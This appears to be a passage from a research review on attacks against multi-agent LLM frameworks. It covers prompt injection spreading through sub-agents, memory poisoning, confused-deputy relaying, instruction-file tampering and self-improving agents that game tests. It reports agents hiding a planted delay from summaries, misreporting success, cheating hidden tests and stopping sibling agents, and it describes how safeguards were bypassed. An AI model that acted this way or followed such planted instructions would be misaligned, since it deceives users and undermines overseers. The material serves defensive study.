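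Routing has produced only small gains where the aim was safety. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested routers on kinds of harmful request that were absent from the routers' training data. Compared with always using the model that had been safest in training, routing reduced harmful answers by 0.7 percentage points with two models to choose from and by 3.1 points with 44. With two models, the router usually sent every test request to that same model. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that face prompt injection, even a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two points. One reason is that few attacks succeeded against the best single model. The router also commits to a model before the agent opens the page that contains the injection, so it can't take the injection into account.

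Using several models could also help catch errors that they don't share. This requires at least two models to read the same material, which a router alone doesn't provide because it sends each request to only one. There is some evidence that models' weaknesses differ, such as the simulation in which GPT-5.6-sol always accepted forged documents that Haiku usually rejected. Bhatti and Vaddina found that an attacker who knew which model would answer could reduce the rate at which GPT-5.4 noticed injections by 19.6 percentage points. The other models' rates didn't change, but they had no room to fall, so this result doesn't show that the models' weaknesses differ. A system could have two different models read each page and check the source when they disagree, though the second reading would use up some of the money that routing saves.

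## Security tests of frameworks that spawn sub-agents

An attack on a router changes which model does a task. When a framework creates a sub-agent, it decides what information the new agent starts with, which tools it has and which other agents it can stop. An attacker can exploit these decisions too.

In early work on attacks between agents, an attack had to compromise each agent in turn. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted instructions in emails, PDFs and web pages. The instructions told the agent reading them to perform a harmful task and to repeat the instructions in its output, where the next agent would read them. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, instructions that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying instructions went further, but they stopped spreading if a single agent failed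 to repeat them.

If a framework copies a parent's memory into each new sub-agent, corrupted information can spread without any agent repeating it. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) study this danger in *When Child Inherits*. They assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent and examine how far the harm can spread, so their results don't show how easy that first compromise is.

### A tree of agents and three rules

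In their model, each agent in the tree has a role, such as planning or retrieval, and a list of operations it may perform, such as spawning or stopping another agent. An agent's role determines which tools it may use. Some sub-agents finish after one task, while others keep a conversation open over many turns.

When a sub-agent starts, it receives all of its parent's memory (full inheritance), a selection made by the parent (partial inheritance), or none of it.

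Cai and colleagues then state three rules that a secure framework should always enforce:

- A sub-agent holds no more of its parent's memory than its mode allows.
- It can use only the tools that its role needs.
- An agent can stop only its own children, except that the root agent can stop any agent.

### How one injection reaches every sub-agent

Suppose a planted instruction enters the root agent's memory before the root spawns any sub-agents, and each new sub-agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory. The root's sub-agents then start with the instruction, as do any sub-agents they spawn, and so on until it has reached every agent in the tree.

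The proof covers only what agents hold in memory, so it doesn't show whether they would act on it. All 3,905 sub-agents in the full OpenClaw tree would hold the instruction. If each had a 1% chance of acting on it, about 39 would do so on average.

Partial inheritance limits the spread, as a simple calculation (not from the paper) shows. Suppose each spawn passes on the planted text with probability *s*, independently of the others. A sub-agent at depth *d* then holds it with probability s^d, and with five children per agent the expected number of sub-agents that hold it is

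5s + (5s)² + (5s)³ + (5s)⁴ + (5s)⁵.

This gives 161 sub-agents if *s* is 0.5, and only five if *s* is 0.2.

To demonstrate inheritance, Cai and colleagues ran OpenClaw 3.13 with a Discord server as the chat channel. They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever someone wrote "popcorn", then had it spawn a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When they wrote "popcorn" to the sub-agent, it read out the file, although nobody had given it that rule directly. They had changed the file in the meantime and the sub-agent reported the new contents, so it was following the rule rather than repeating an old answer. The rule was harmless and came from the user, so the test doesn't show that a sub-agent would follow an outsider's rule as readily.

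Current documentation supports only part of this finding. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* says that an ordinary sub-agent starts with a clean conversation unless the parent requests a copy, while one bound to a chat thread gets a copy of the parent's conversation by default. The manual for version 2026.5.7 gives the same defaults and lists Discord as the only channel with such threads, so the joke-teller was probably bound to a thread and received the conversation by design. The paper's broader claim, that a spawned sub-agent receives the parent's complete state, does not hold for ordinary sub-agents. A sub-agent that starts with a clean conversation breaks the chain of copies in its branch, unless the planted text is also in its brief or in an instruction file it loads.

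### Who labels the memory

The proposed remedy, role-limited memory, gives each piece of an agent's memory a sensitivity label, such as public, task-local or privileged. A new sub-agent receives only the pieces its role is allowed to see. The popcorn rule would be task-local, so the joke-teller would not receive it.

The largest gap in Cai and colleagues' proposal is accurate labelling, which they leave to future work. The model that writes a memory could label it, but the text being labelled might influence the label. Lee and Tiwari found a similar weakness when they had GPT-4o rate the importance of memories from 1 to 10. GPT-4o rated their planted instructions 1.9 on average, but 10 when the text also asked for the top rating.

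A program could instead assign labels by source, for example by treating everything from the web as untrusted, and planted text could not change those labels. But much of an agent's memory consists of summaries of several sources. If each summary takes the strictest label among its sources, most of the memory may soon be off limits to the sub-agents that need it. Users can't easily do the labelling either, because they see few of the notes that agents make.

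Labeling information by sensitivity also doesn't keep out false information. In the shop example, a wrong finding about version 5 of the payment library would come from a public page, so it would count as public and every sub-agent could receive it. Stopping it would require a separate label for how far to trust the source.

### Corrections that miss running sub-agents

A sub-agent gets a copy of its parent's memory when it is spawned, and later changes to the parent's memory don't reach it. If the parent finds a corrupted item and deletes it, a sub-agent that is already running still has the item and may act on it. Likewise, if the shop owner tells the root agent halfway through the task to leave the checkout page alone, sub-agents that are already running don't receive the instruction. Limiting what a sub-agent inherits doesn't solve this, because even a small copy can become outdated.

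The deleted-item result follows from the model and was not tested, but it needs little testing because it holds wherever a sub-agent has its own copy and nothing updates it. Cai and colleagues tested a different case, using a shared file that listed a resource as safe. The main agent read the file and recorded that it had verified the resource, while a sub-agent changed the listing to "compromised", so the record and the file disagreed at the end. Any two programs that share a file can have this problem, with or without inherited memory.

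An outdated copy can outlast the agent it came from. In OpenClaw, sub-agents keep running after their parent finishes or times out, and unfinished ones can resume after OpenClaw restarts. A user can send a correction to a running sub-agent but has to know which ones need it. Fully resetting the conversation cancels its unfinished sub-agents, which removes their outdated copies along with their work in progress.

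Cai and colleagues propose a revision log, a shared list to which the framework can only add entries. The log records each time someone updates or withdraws a piece of memory, and a sub-agent checks the log before using that piece. In the file test, the log would have shown that the file had changed since the main agent read it. A model might skip the check, so they also suggest a stronger version in which the framework blocks any action based on outdated memory.

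But the log can only withdraw the original item. If a sub-agent has already concluded from a false finding that the upgrade is safe, that conclusion stays in its context, and linking it to the finding would require provenance. Someone also has to notice the corruption before the item can be withdrawn. Nothing in the log distinguishes a genuine update from an attacker's, so a false "correction" would spread through it just as well.

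### More tools than the task needs

Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw's limits on tools by spawning a sub-agent for an unrelated task, then instructing it to run a malicious program disguised as an audio file and set the program to start whenever the user logged in. The sub-agent did both, and OpenClaw did not block or flag any of this. The researchers had enabled command-line access themselves and used the disguise to get past the model vendor's safeguards, so the result shows how much damage a sub-agent can do after those safeguards fail.

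In another test, the researchers told one sub-agent, which reported Bitcoin prices, to stop another that was tracking the price. The first sub-agent stopped the second, although they had the same parent and neither had authority over the other. An attacker could use this to remove an agent that checks the others' work.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* still supports the first finding. A sub-agent gets the tools of its parent or of the agent it runs as, except for a fixed list that includes scheduling and direct messages. Operators can remove more, but the defaults don't depend on the task. Access to login credentials doesn't depend on the task either, and OpenClaw has no setting that blocks an agent's access to the shared ones.

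Current documentation gives less support to the second finding. OpenClaw now limits its cancellation tool to an agent's own branch, and a sub-agent at the bottom of the tree can't cancel another session's work. Cai and colleagues attribute the stop to the agent's reasoning and don't name a command, so it is unclear whether this limit would have prevented the stop.

The proposed remedy for both flaws is a capability registry. When a parent spawns a sub-agent, the framework records the tools and operations that the new agent may use, and a separate layer checks every call against this record. The record never changes, so nothing the sub-agent reads later can give it more permissions. A parent can't grant a permission it lacks, and a parent with permission to stop agents can stop only the ones it spawned.

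Such a registry is hard to apply to the command line, a single tool that lets an agent read, delete or send almost anything. Blocking it would have stopped the disguised program, but a programming agent can't do much without it. If the command line is allowed, the registry has to check individual commands, which is much harder than checking a tool's name.

### What the demonstrations prove

Cai and colleagues repeated their tests with models from five more vendors (MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI) and found the same flaws with all five. They conclude that the fault lies in the framework and that changing the model gives no meaningful protection. The tests support the first conclusion, but the second would require success rates, since one model might comply every time and another once in fifty attempts. The paper gives neither success rates nor the number of attempts for any of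 the demonstrations, so they show that a failure can happen but not how often. The paper also reports no test of the remedies.

In two other open-source frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, sub-agents inherit less from their parents, which makes them harder to corrupt. Each one does a single task and starts from a prompt written for its role, so planted text reaches it only if the parent includes it. Neither framework has the long-running sub-agents that made it possible to stop a sibling. But later corrections don't reach a running sub-agent, and neither framework restricts tools by role, though Hermes does ask the user before running certain critical commands. Cai and colleagues attribute the better result to missing features rather than deliberate protection, so it could disappear as the frameworks add features.

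### How relaying makes a request credible

A planted request can also spread through ordinary reports, without any copied memory. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) used web pages and files whose text imitated an error message and presented a harmful action as the fix. The sub-agent that read the text reported the error to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. The orchestrator received the request as a sub-agent's error report rather than as outside text, and told another agent to apply the fix. Security researchers call the first sub-agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

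The researchers tested three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, in five set-ups with models from 2024. For malicious web pages, the paper gives average success rates of 45–64%, but its results for individual models imply a range of 49–77%, apparently because it swaps AutoGen's web-page and local-file averages. Standard prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of runs. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but web-page attacks succeeded in 58–90% of its runs, depending on the set-up.

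A refusal by one agent did not always protect the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote it as an example, with a comment that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent noted the danger in its code but reported success, so the orchestrator never received the warning.

These results don't isolate the effect of relaying, because the fake errors also differed in wording from the standard injections. A cleaner test would show the same text directly to the agent that runs code. The attack's success rate was highest, at 77%, when agents took turns in a fixed order. No orchestrator chose the next agent in that set-up, so the attack doesn't depend on misleading an orchestrator.

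When Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, the success of their attack fell by only 5%. Marking agent text with a special symbol still let 76% of attacks through. Combining the two defences stopped all the attacks, but this result covers only attacks that the researchers had written by hand.

### Sub-agents that cannot see the purpose

Role-limited memory has a drawback, because a sub-agent that knows little about the task can't tell when something is wrong with the task. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested how a single agent and five multi-agent designs, all running on GPT-4o, responded to harmful requests. Three of the multi-agent designs have a central orchestrator. In the other two, Swarm and a version of LangGraph, agents hand work directly to each other. The table shows the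 percentage of harmful tasks each system completed.

| System | Risky code | Injected prompts | Harmful web tasks | Harmful tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Magentic-One, central | 83.7 | 92.5 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| LangGraph, central | 52.8 | 75.6 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| OpenAI Agents, central | 69.8 | 70.7 | – | 20.5 |
| Swarm | 73.0 | 99.0 | 15.9 | 65.9 |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5 | 84.0 | 17.6 | 27.6 |

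The multi-agent designs completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent in 12 of the 19 comparisons. Some of this apparent safety was only poor performance. On risky code, the central LangGraph design attempted 88% of the tasks without refusing, compared with 72% for the single agent, but often failed to complete them. On harmful tool use, it did better because it refused 79.5% of the requests at once. The outcomes reported for OpenAI Agents on harmful tool use add up to 113%, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

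Magentic-One gives its sub-agents very small steps, such as opening a website or clicking a button. In 66% of the harmful web tasks, none of its agents objected, compared with 30% in the central LangGraph design, whose sub-agents receive larger pieces of work. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the small steps, which hide the purpose of the task. The two systems also plan differently, so the comparison doesn't prove this. Magentic-One also has no instruction to stop if its planner refuses a task, so it passes the work to sub-agents anyway. They usually refuse too, but the decision is then left to the agents that know least about the task.

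Most of these requests came from a malicious user, and only the injected prompts resemble corrupted information. But the same weakness would affect a corrupted brief, because a sub-agent that receives only "delete this file" can't check whether the deletion fits what the user wanted. One compromise would be to withhold most of the parent's memory but pass on the user's original request word for word, since it is short and usually more trustworthy than the rest of the context. In the small test with gpt-researcher, repeating the request at each round of planning roughly halved the share of planted claims.

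### Fourteen routes into one system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how often attacks succeed and tested defences similar to some that Cai and colleagues only propose. They built a system of six agents for analysing financial documents and attacked it through 14 routes, using 50 attack texts for each. They tested three models from 2024 and report the highest success rate among them for each route, so attacks on a typical system using these models would succeed somewhat less often. The table groups the routes by where the attack enters.

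| Entry point | Routes | Basic prompts only | With role-limited tools | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 3 | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool output | 4 | 43% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's decisions | 3 | 28% | 16% | 3.4% |

Tool output was the most dangerous entry point, where attacks using planted documents succeeded in 48% of attempts. Attacks through messages between agents worked less often, but those messages never pass through a filter at the edge of the system. Attacks on the orchestrator included sending work to the wrong agent, corrupting the combined result and keeping a compromised task running.

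The results for role-limited tools are the closest available evidence on capability registries. The limits stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but had no effect on attacks through messages between agents; an agent with few tools can still accept a false message and pass it on.

The other three defences were signed messages, a filter on everything that enters or leaves an agent, and a monitor for unusual communication. The filter reduced attacks through tool output from 43% to 9.5%, with false alarms on 2.3% of messages. Signing reduced attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, although a compromised agent could presumably still sign its own false report.

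Paul and Nandy report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with all four defences. Weighting their four results by the number of routes gives 3.2% rather than 4.2%. Both figures apply only to a fixed set of attack texts. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences could do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

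## Corruption that persists through memory and self-modification

Unlike a sub-agent's context, the files that an agent writes remain when the task ends, and agents in later tasks may start from them.

### What outlasts a task

An agent can change later behaviour in four main ways.

| What the agent changes | What remains after the task | Who reads or runs it next |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in memory | Facts, preferences and lessons | The same agent, or later sub-agents of the same kind |
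| Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Standing rules for a project | The root agent and most sub-agents, for everyone on the project |
| Skills and agent definitions | Procedures, prompts and lists of tools | Any agent that uses the skill, or every new sub-agent of that kind |
| Its own code | New tools or ways of working | Every later version built on that code |

A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it.

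In Claude Code, agent definitions are ordinary text files, so any program that can write to the project folder can change them. A running session detects an edit within a few seconds and applies it to the next sub-agent of that kind. A new file can also replace a built-in agent such as Explore. Anthropic advises teams to keep project definitions in a version control system such as Git, which records every change to them. An edit can then reach colleagues along with the code.

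Until the user marks the project folder as trusted, Claude Code skips any automatic commands and tool servers that the sub-agent's definition file would start. But it still runs the sub-agent with whatever standing prompt the file contains.

### One false note

Suppose the web reader in the shop example misreads the release notes and reports that version 5 keeps the old refund function. The sub-agent at depth 1 accepts the report and adds the claim to the project's CLAUDE.md file.

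How many agents a note reaches depends on which file it is in. Claude Code doesn't load the main conversation's automatic memory into ordinary sub-agents, so a note there would reach them only if the root agent repeated it in a brief. Sub-agents that load CLAUDE.md read its contents directly. If five colleagues share the project and each runs four tasks a day, with three such sub-agents per task, 80 agents, including the root agents, read a line in that file every day.

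Some sub-agents will build on the outdated information in CLAUDE.md. One writes a test that calls the old function on a stand-in for the payment library, and the test passes. Another describes the old refund process in the shop's documentation. Both the test and the documentation will still be wrong after someone corrects CLAUDE.md.

### A dependency that writes instructions

Attackers can use the same files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of Codex, which takes project instructions from AGENTS.md. NVIDIA's security team wrote a malicious library and a small program that depended on it and printed a greeting. They then asked Codex to change the greeting.

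When the program ran during the task, the library looked for a setting that identifies Codex's environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the user's request and leave the delay out of its summaries. Codex added the delay and a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds little to the risk of a compromised dependency. The library could already run its own code, so it could have delayed the program without Codex. But the attack put the delay in the project's own source code, so if a reviewer accepts the change, the delay remains even after the team removes the library. The AGENTS.md file may not last as long, because Codex ran the task in a fresh environment and the file was not under version control. NVIDIA describes a single demonstration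 and gives no success rate.

Corruption can also enter through skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a malicious skill can add lines to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the agent can't distinguish them from lines the user wrote. The lines usually remain after the user removes the skill. An attacker may not need a skill. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) considers an attacker who uploads a useful instruction file to a public marketplace and hides in it an instruction to import a malicious package.

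### Planting a memory

An attack on memory succeeds only if the agent stores the false entry, retrieves it in a later task, and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step with six models. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to plant a false memory about the user. Some memories concerned preferences or beliefs, and others were rules for actions, such as where to upload files. The table gives the range across models for later tasks on a related subject.

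| Step | Preferences and beliefs | Rules for actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model stores the memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| A later task retrieves it | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| The agent acts on it, once retrieved | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All three steps | 41–74% | 3–66% |

On unrelated tasks, the whole attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to fool and stored only 6.5% of the false rules for actions. Its public web version stored 24 of 25 planted memories in a manual check, but Pulipaka and colleagues had picked attacks that had already worked. The check confirms that the weakness exists in the product but doesn't show how common it is.

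Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, attacked Claude Code and OpenClaw. They ran both programs on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results are only weak evidence about Claude itself. In each attack, a quiz question contained a hidden request to remember a rule, for example that the user wants a certain address invited to every new calendar event. Claude Code stored the rule in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw in 73.7%. Once the rule was stored, Claude Code followed it in 81.7% of later tasks and OpenClaw in 55.5%. Multiplying the two rates for each model and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of roughly 55% for Claude Code and 40% for OpenClaw.

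They also tested a warning, placed before and after the user's prompt, not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation and to ask before disclosing information because of a stored rule. When the calendar attack arrived in a PDF, the warning cut the rate at which Claude Code stored the rule from 83.3% to 6.7%. When the attack arrived as plain text, the rate fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. Once the rule was in memory, the agent followed it 96.7% of the time with or without the warning, probably because the stored rule looked like the user's own wish and nothing showed that it came from a document.

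*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a planted instruction lasts in five memory systems. It added the instruction to a single tool result, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. In series that stayed within one area, such as banking or travel, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the system. With the instruction's wording tuned to each system, the range was 9–46%.

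The instruction could also spread to new memory entries when an agent retrieved it, acted on it and recorded what it had done. With the memory system A-MEM and tuned wording, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved planted material retrieved at least one of these new entries. Deleting the original entry would have left the new ones in place.

The attack was much less effective when memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks covered several areas, with the agent carrying out the attacker's aim in only 0–5.3% of later tasks. Even so, the most vulnerable system, Memora, failed at least once in 45% of task series. Tests that start with an empty memory may overstate the risk per task for an assistant that someone has used for months.

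### Lessons that go wrong without an attacker

A stored lesson can become false by losing a condition. In one example from *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on how agents form lessons, an agent has successfully restarted failing services, but only on test copies that no customer was using. The correct lesson is to restart a failing service if it is isolated from customers and otherwise to return to the previous release, whereas the faulty lesson is to restart it in every case. This error could as easily happen by accident as through an attack.

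Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful drift in agents that learn from their own work. One coding agent solved ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests it answered with harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. The main comparison is between the agent with memory and without it, so part of the drop in refusals could come from having a long block of coding advice in the context, whatever the advice says.

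A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had dropped sharply. The case shows how an agent can generalize from one misleading success, although Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions at each point.

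Tools that agents make for themselves can have similar problems. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could make a tool for a harmless first task and then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The paper's introduction gives over 76%, but only GPT-4o reached 76%. In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool itself was sound but the agent used it carelessly, so inspecting the tool would not have been enough.

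### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. The system keeps an archive of versions and picks one to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% with the same underlying model. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 86.7% for the method on SWE-bench Pro.

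Each version of a self-improving agent inherits the changes made to earlier ones. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that a change that cheats the test can therefore last and build up over many rounds. In one *SpecBench* (2026) study, agents repeatedly revised a piece of code while seeing only public tests. In 73.8% of the attempts on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the visible score rose but results on hidden tests did not. Those agents were rewriting their solutions rather than themselves, so the study doesn't show whether the cheating would have passed to later versions of an agent.

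Cheating declined in one line of self-improving agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested agents on 38 tasks that had not been used to select them. The first agent cheated on 55% of the tasks, a later version on 39% and the latest on 32%. A human-designed agent cheated on 39%. The latest agent cheated on about three fewer tasks than the human-designed one, a difference that could be due to chance.

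The benchmark that guides self-modification can also be corrupt. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) used the Darwin Gödel Machine and two similar systems to evolve self-modifying agents on a poisoned benchmark. The resulting agents wrote vulnerable code on neutral tasks they had not seen before, and they still did so after further rounds of evolution. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a compiler that secretly adds a back door to programs, including new versions of itself.

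In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can't edit the archive of earlier versions or the rule for choosing which one to modify. Some later systems, such as Hyperagents, also let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). A fault in that procedure could affect every later change.

### Why a single check fails

A review of an agent doesn't cover changes made afterward. A user can read and approve a Claude Code agent definition, but the text may change before a sub-agent starts from it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works, so the agent that finishes a task may differ from the one that started it.

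Small risks add up over edits as they do over hops. If each edit independently has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting fault, the chance of at least one fault after a chain of 80 edits is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55,

however carefully someone checked the first version. If a reviewer examines every edit and catches nine faults in ten, the chance falls to about 8%. (The 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a branching tree, so most chains in it are shorter.)

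A memory entry can also become wrong without changing. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PDF with payment instructions for a supplier that are valid until 30 June. The agent reads it in May and stores the account details but not the expiry date. In July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. The stored account details would have passed a check against the PDF in May.

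Other entries do harm only in combination, or when a particular event occurs. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checking entries when they are written works much less well against such attacks than against plainly false entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a check on a single step can't cover both the source of an entry and the harmful action it leads to. When the agent stores the entry, the action hasn't happened yet, and when the agent acts, the original web page is no longer in its context. A second check at the time of use needs provenance, a record of where the entry came from, to connect the action to the page.

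### Undoing a bad edit

Version history is the easiest remedy for corrupted files, since most software projects already have it. The shop's developers could look up when the false line entered CLAUDE.md and restore the earlier text. Similar tools exist for memory. Google's Vertex AI keeps revisions of individual memories, and *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent's whole memory to an earlier state, although this also discards everything true that the agent has learned since.

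Agents often fail to remove bad memory entries without also losing good ones. Chen and colleagues ran 310 attacks on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. They then asked each agent with a poisoned memory to repair it, without naming the false entry. The agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of cases, but in only 56.1% did they also keep a good memory they were supposed to preserve. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, OpenClaw did both in 93% of cases and another agent program, Hermes, in 24%, so successful repair depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

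Rollback must also cover anything derived from the bad entry. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists such derived items as summaries, search indices, skills, permissions, cached plans and shared files, and notes that recovery covers only the ones that someone finds. In a case from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent had stored the wrong label for a button in three entries. To restore the right answer, the system had to repeat the steps that had relied on those entries as well as delete them. In the shop, someone would likewise have to rewrite the test and the documentation.

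Knowing where each memory entry came from makes this search easier. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a poisoned memory on its own benchmark. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best result, while a program that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the false entries looked plausible. No automatic method could separate a false instruction from a true entry that contained it, so *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review. Deletion by source would also miss the shop's false line, because it began as an honest misreading of genuine release notes.

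### Preventing the next one

Making instruction files read-only keeps an agent from adding false rules, but it also keeps the agent from adding useful ones. The restriction has to apply to every program in the environment, because in NVIDIA's test the library wrote the file and Codex only read it. It also has to stop programs from creating new instruction files. Claude Code offers partial protection by letting an organisation's administrators install agent definitions that take priority over project files with the same name.

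Expiry dates suit facts that go out of date, such as version numbers and payment details. The program that manages the memory should store and enforce the date, because an agent may drop it, as in the payment example. Expiry is slow to remove a note that was false from the start. If the line in the shop's CLAUDE.md had expired after 30 days (about 22 working days), agents would still have loaded it about 1,760 times.

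Human review can catch the widest range of faults, since a person can open the release notes and compare. The reviewer has to read the changed lines rather than rely on a summary, because the comment in NVIDIA's test was meant to keep the delay out of the summary. Reviewing a change before it joins the shared project protects colleagues, but the session that made the edit may already be using it. To avoid this, a team could have its agents propose edits to instruction files and definitions in a separate folder, and copy them over only after someone approves them. Few teams could read every note their agents write, so it makes sense to start with the files that nearly every agent loads.

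## What records of agents in use show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set up the delegation themselves. How much those results matter in practice depends partly on how often agents delegate in ordinary work. Researchers can measure this from session logs, which Claude Code and Codex keep by default.

### How often programming agents delegate

Rong He made the most detailed count, analysing 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions in which the agent used at least one tool. The agent spawned at least one sub-agent in 563 of them (7.8%). Agents created just one sub-agent in 74.5% of the rounds in which they spawned any, and the average was 1.49. None of the sub-agents spawned sub-agents of their own.

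Rong He also measured 2,546 spawns, or about 4.5 per delegating session. The parent's brief to the sub-agent averaged 2,640 characters. The sub-agent's report back averaged 5,054, only about 20% more than the average tool result (4,194). A sub-agent that made ten average tool calls would therefore return to its parent about an eighth as much text as it had received from those calls.

Agents delegated to sub-agents far more often in long sessions. They did so in 27–30% of sessions with more than 160 tool results. Part of this difference is artificial, because a sub-agent's own tool calls count towards the session's total.

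Agents that work alone also rely on summaries. When a context is nearly full, the program can compact it by replacing the earlier conversation with a short summary. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7% of 4,265 sessions, which made compaction about as common as delegation. In Rong He's larger set, compaction reduced the context to a median of 15% of its length. So a single agent can lose a caveat from the release notes much as a parent can.

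Rong He's paper doesn't identify the people who ran the sessions, but its totals of 8,058 sessions and 743,819 tool calls exactly match those of a public dataset from SyFI, a research lab at the University of Washington. The lab's members recorded their own daily work, and Zhu, Jacob and colleagues warn that the data reflect the members' particular projects and habits. The 7.8% comes from only 52 users in one group of specialists, and may be far from the rate among programmers in general.

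### Why no sub-agent spawned another

The sessions in SyFI's dataset date from 23 September 2025 to 24 July 2026. Anthropic introduced nesting in Claude Code on 10 June and switched it off on 21 July, so it was on by default for only 41 of those 305 days. Codex doesn't allow nesting by default.

If the 563 delegating sessions were spread evenly over the period, about 76 would fall within those 41 days. Finding no nesting in 76 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and the evidence is weaker still because some of the 76 would be Codex sessions. The even spread is a guess. The dataset nearly doubled after its first release in June, but some of the added sessions may be old ones from new users.

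The current default allows nesting again, but it took effect on the last day the dataset covers, so the dataset has almost no evidence of how often agents nest under it.

The way Claude Code stores its logs could also hide nested spawns. According to Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file*, the parent's log contains only a summary of each sub-agent's run (its duration, token total, number of calls per tool and final report). The individual steps, including any nested spawn, are in a separate file. The dataset probably includes these files, since SyFI instructs contributors to pack the folder that contains them, and Rong He found sub-agents' tool calls in the sessions' totals.

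### When agents delegate

Agents in these sessions tended to delegate early. Rong He had trouble establishing this. Agents delegated more often in sessions with more tool calls, but delegating itself adds tool calls. Counting only the calls made before an agent first spawned a sub-agent reversed the result, but that was also an artifact, because a session in which the agent delegated in the third round then counted as very short.

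The better test used the 502,718 rounds up to each session's first spawn and compared contexts of different sizes at the same point in a session. When the context held twice as much tool output, the odds of a spawn were about 3% lower. Spawns also became much rarer as sessions went on, though some of that decline may be because sessions that would never have delegated made up a growing share of those left in the comparison.

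A parent that delegates in its first few rounds has read little of the material itself, so it writes the brief with limited knowledge of the task and has few facts to check the sub-agent's report against. This is an inference from the timing, as the dataset contains no text from the briefs or reports.

Agents behave differently on large tasks. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) recorded three coding agents on long programming problems. Codex delegated early, but in many runs it never had two sub-agents working at once. Claude Code delegated later, and in the median run it had several sub-agents working at once for more than half the time. Its workflow scripts also created agents to review the work in later stages. Researchers chose these tasks for their length, so the results are a poor guide to everyday use.

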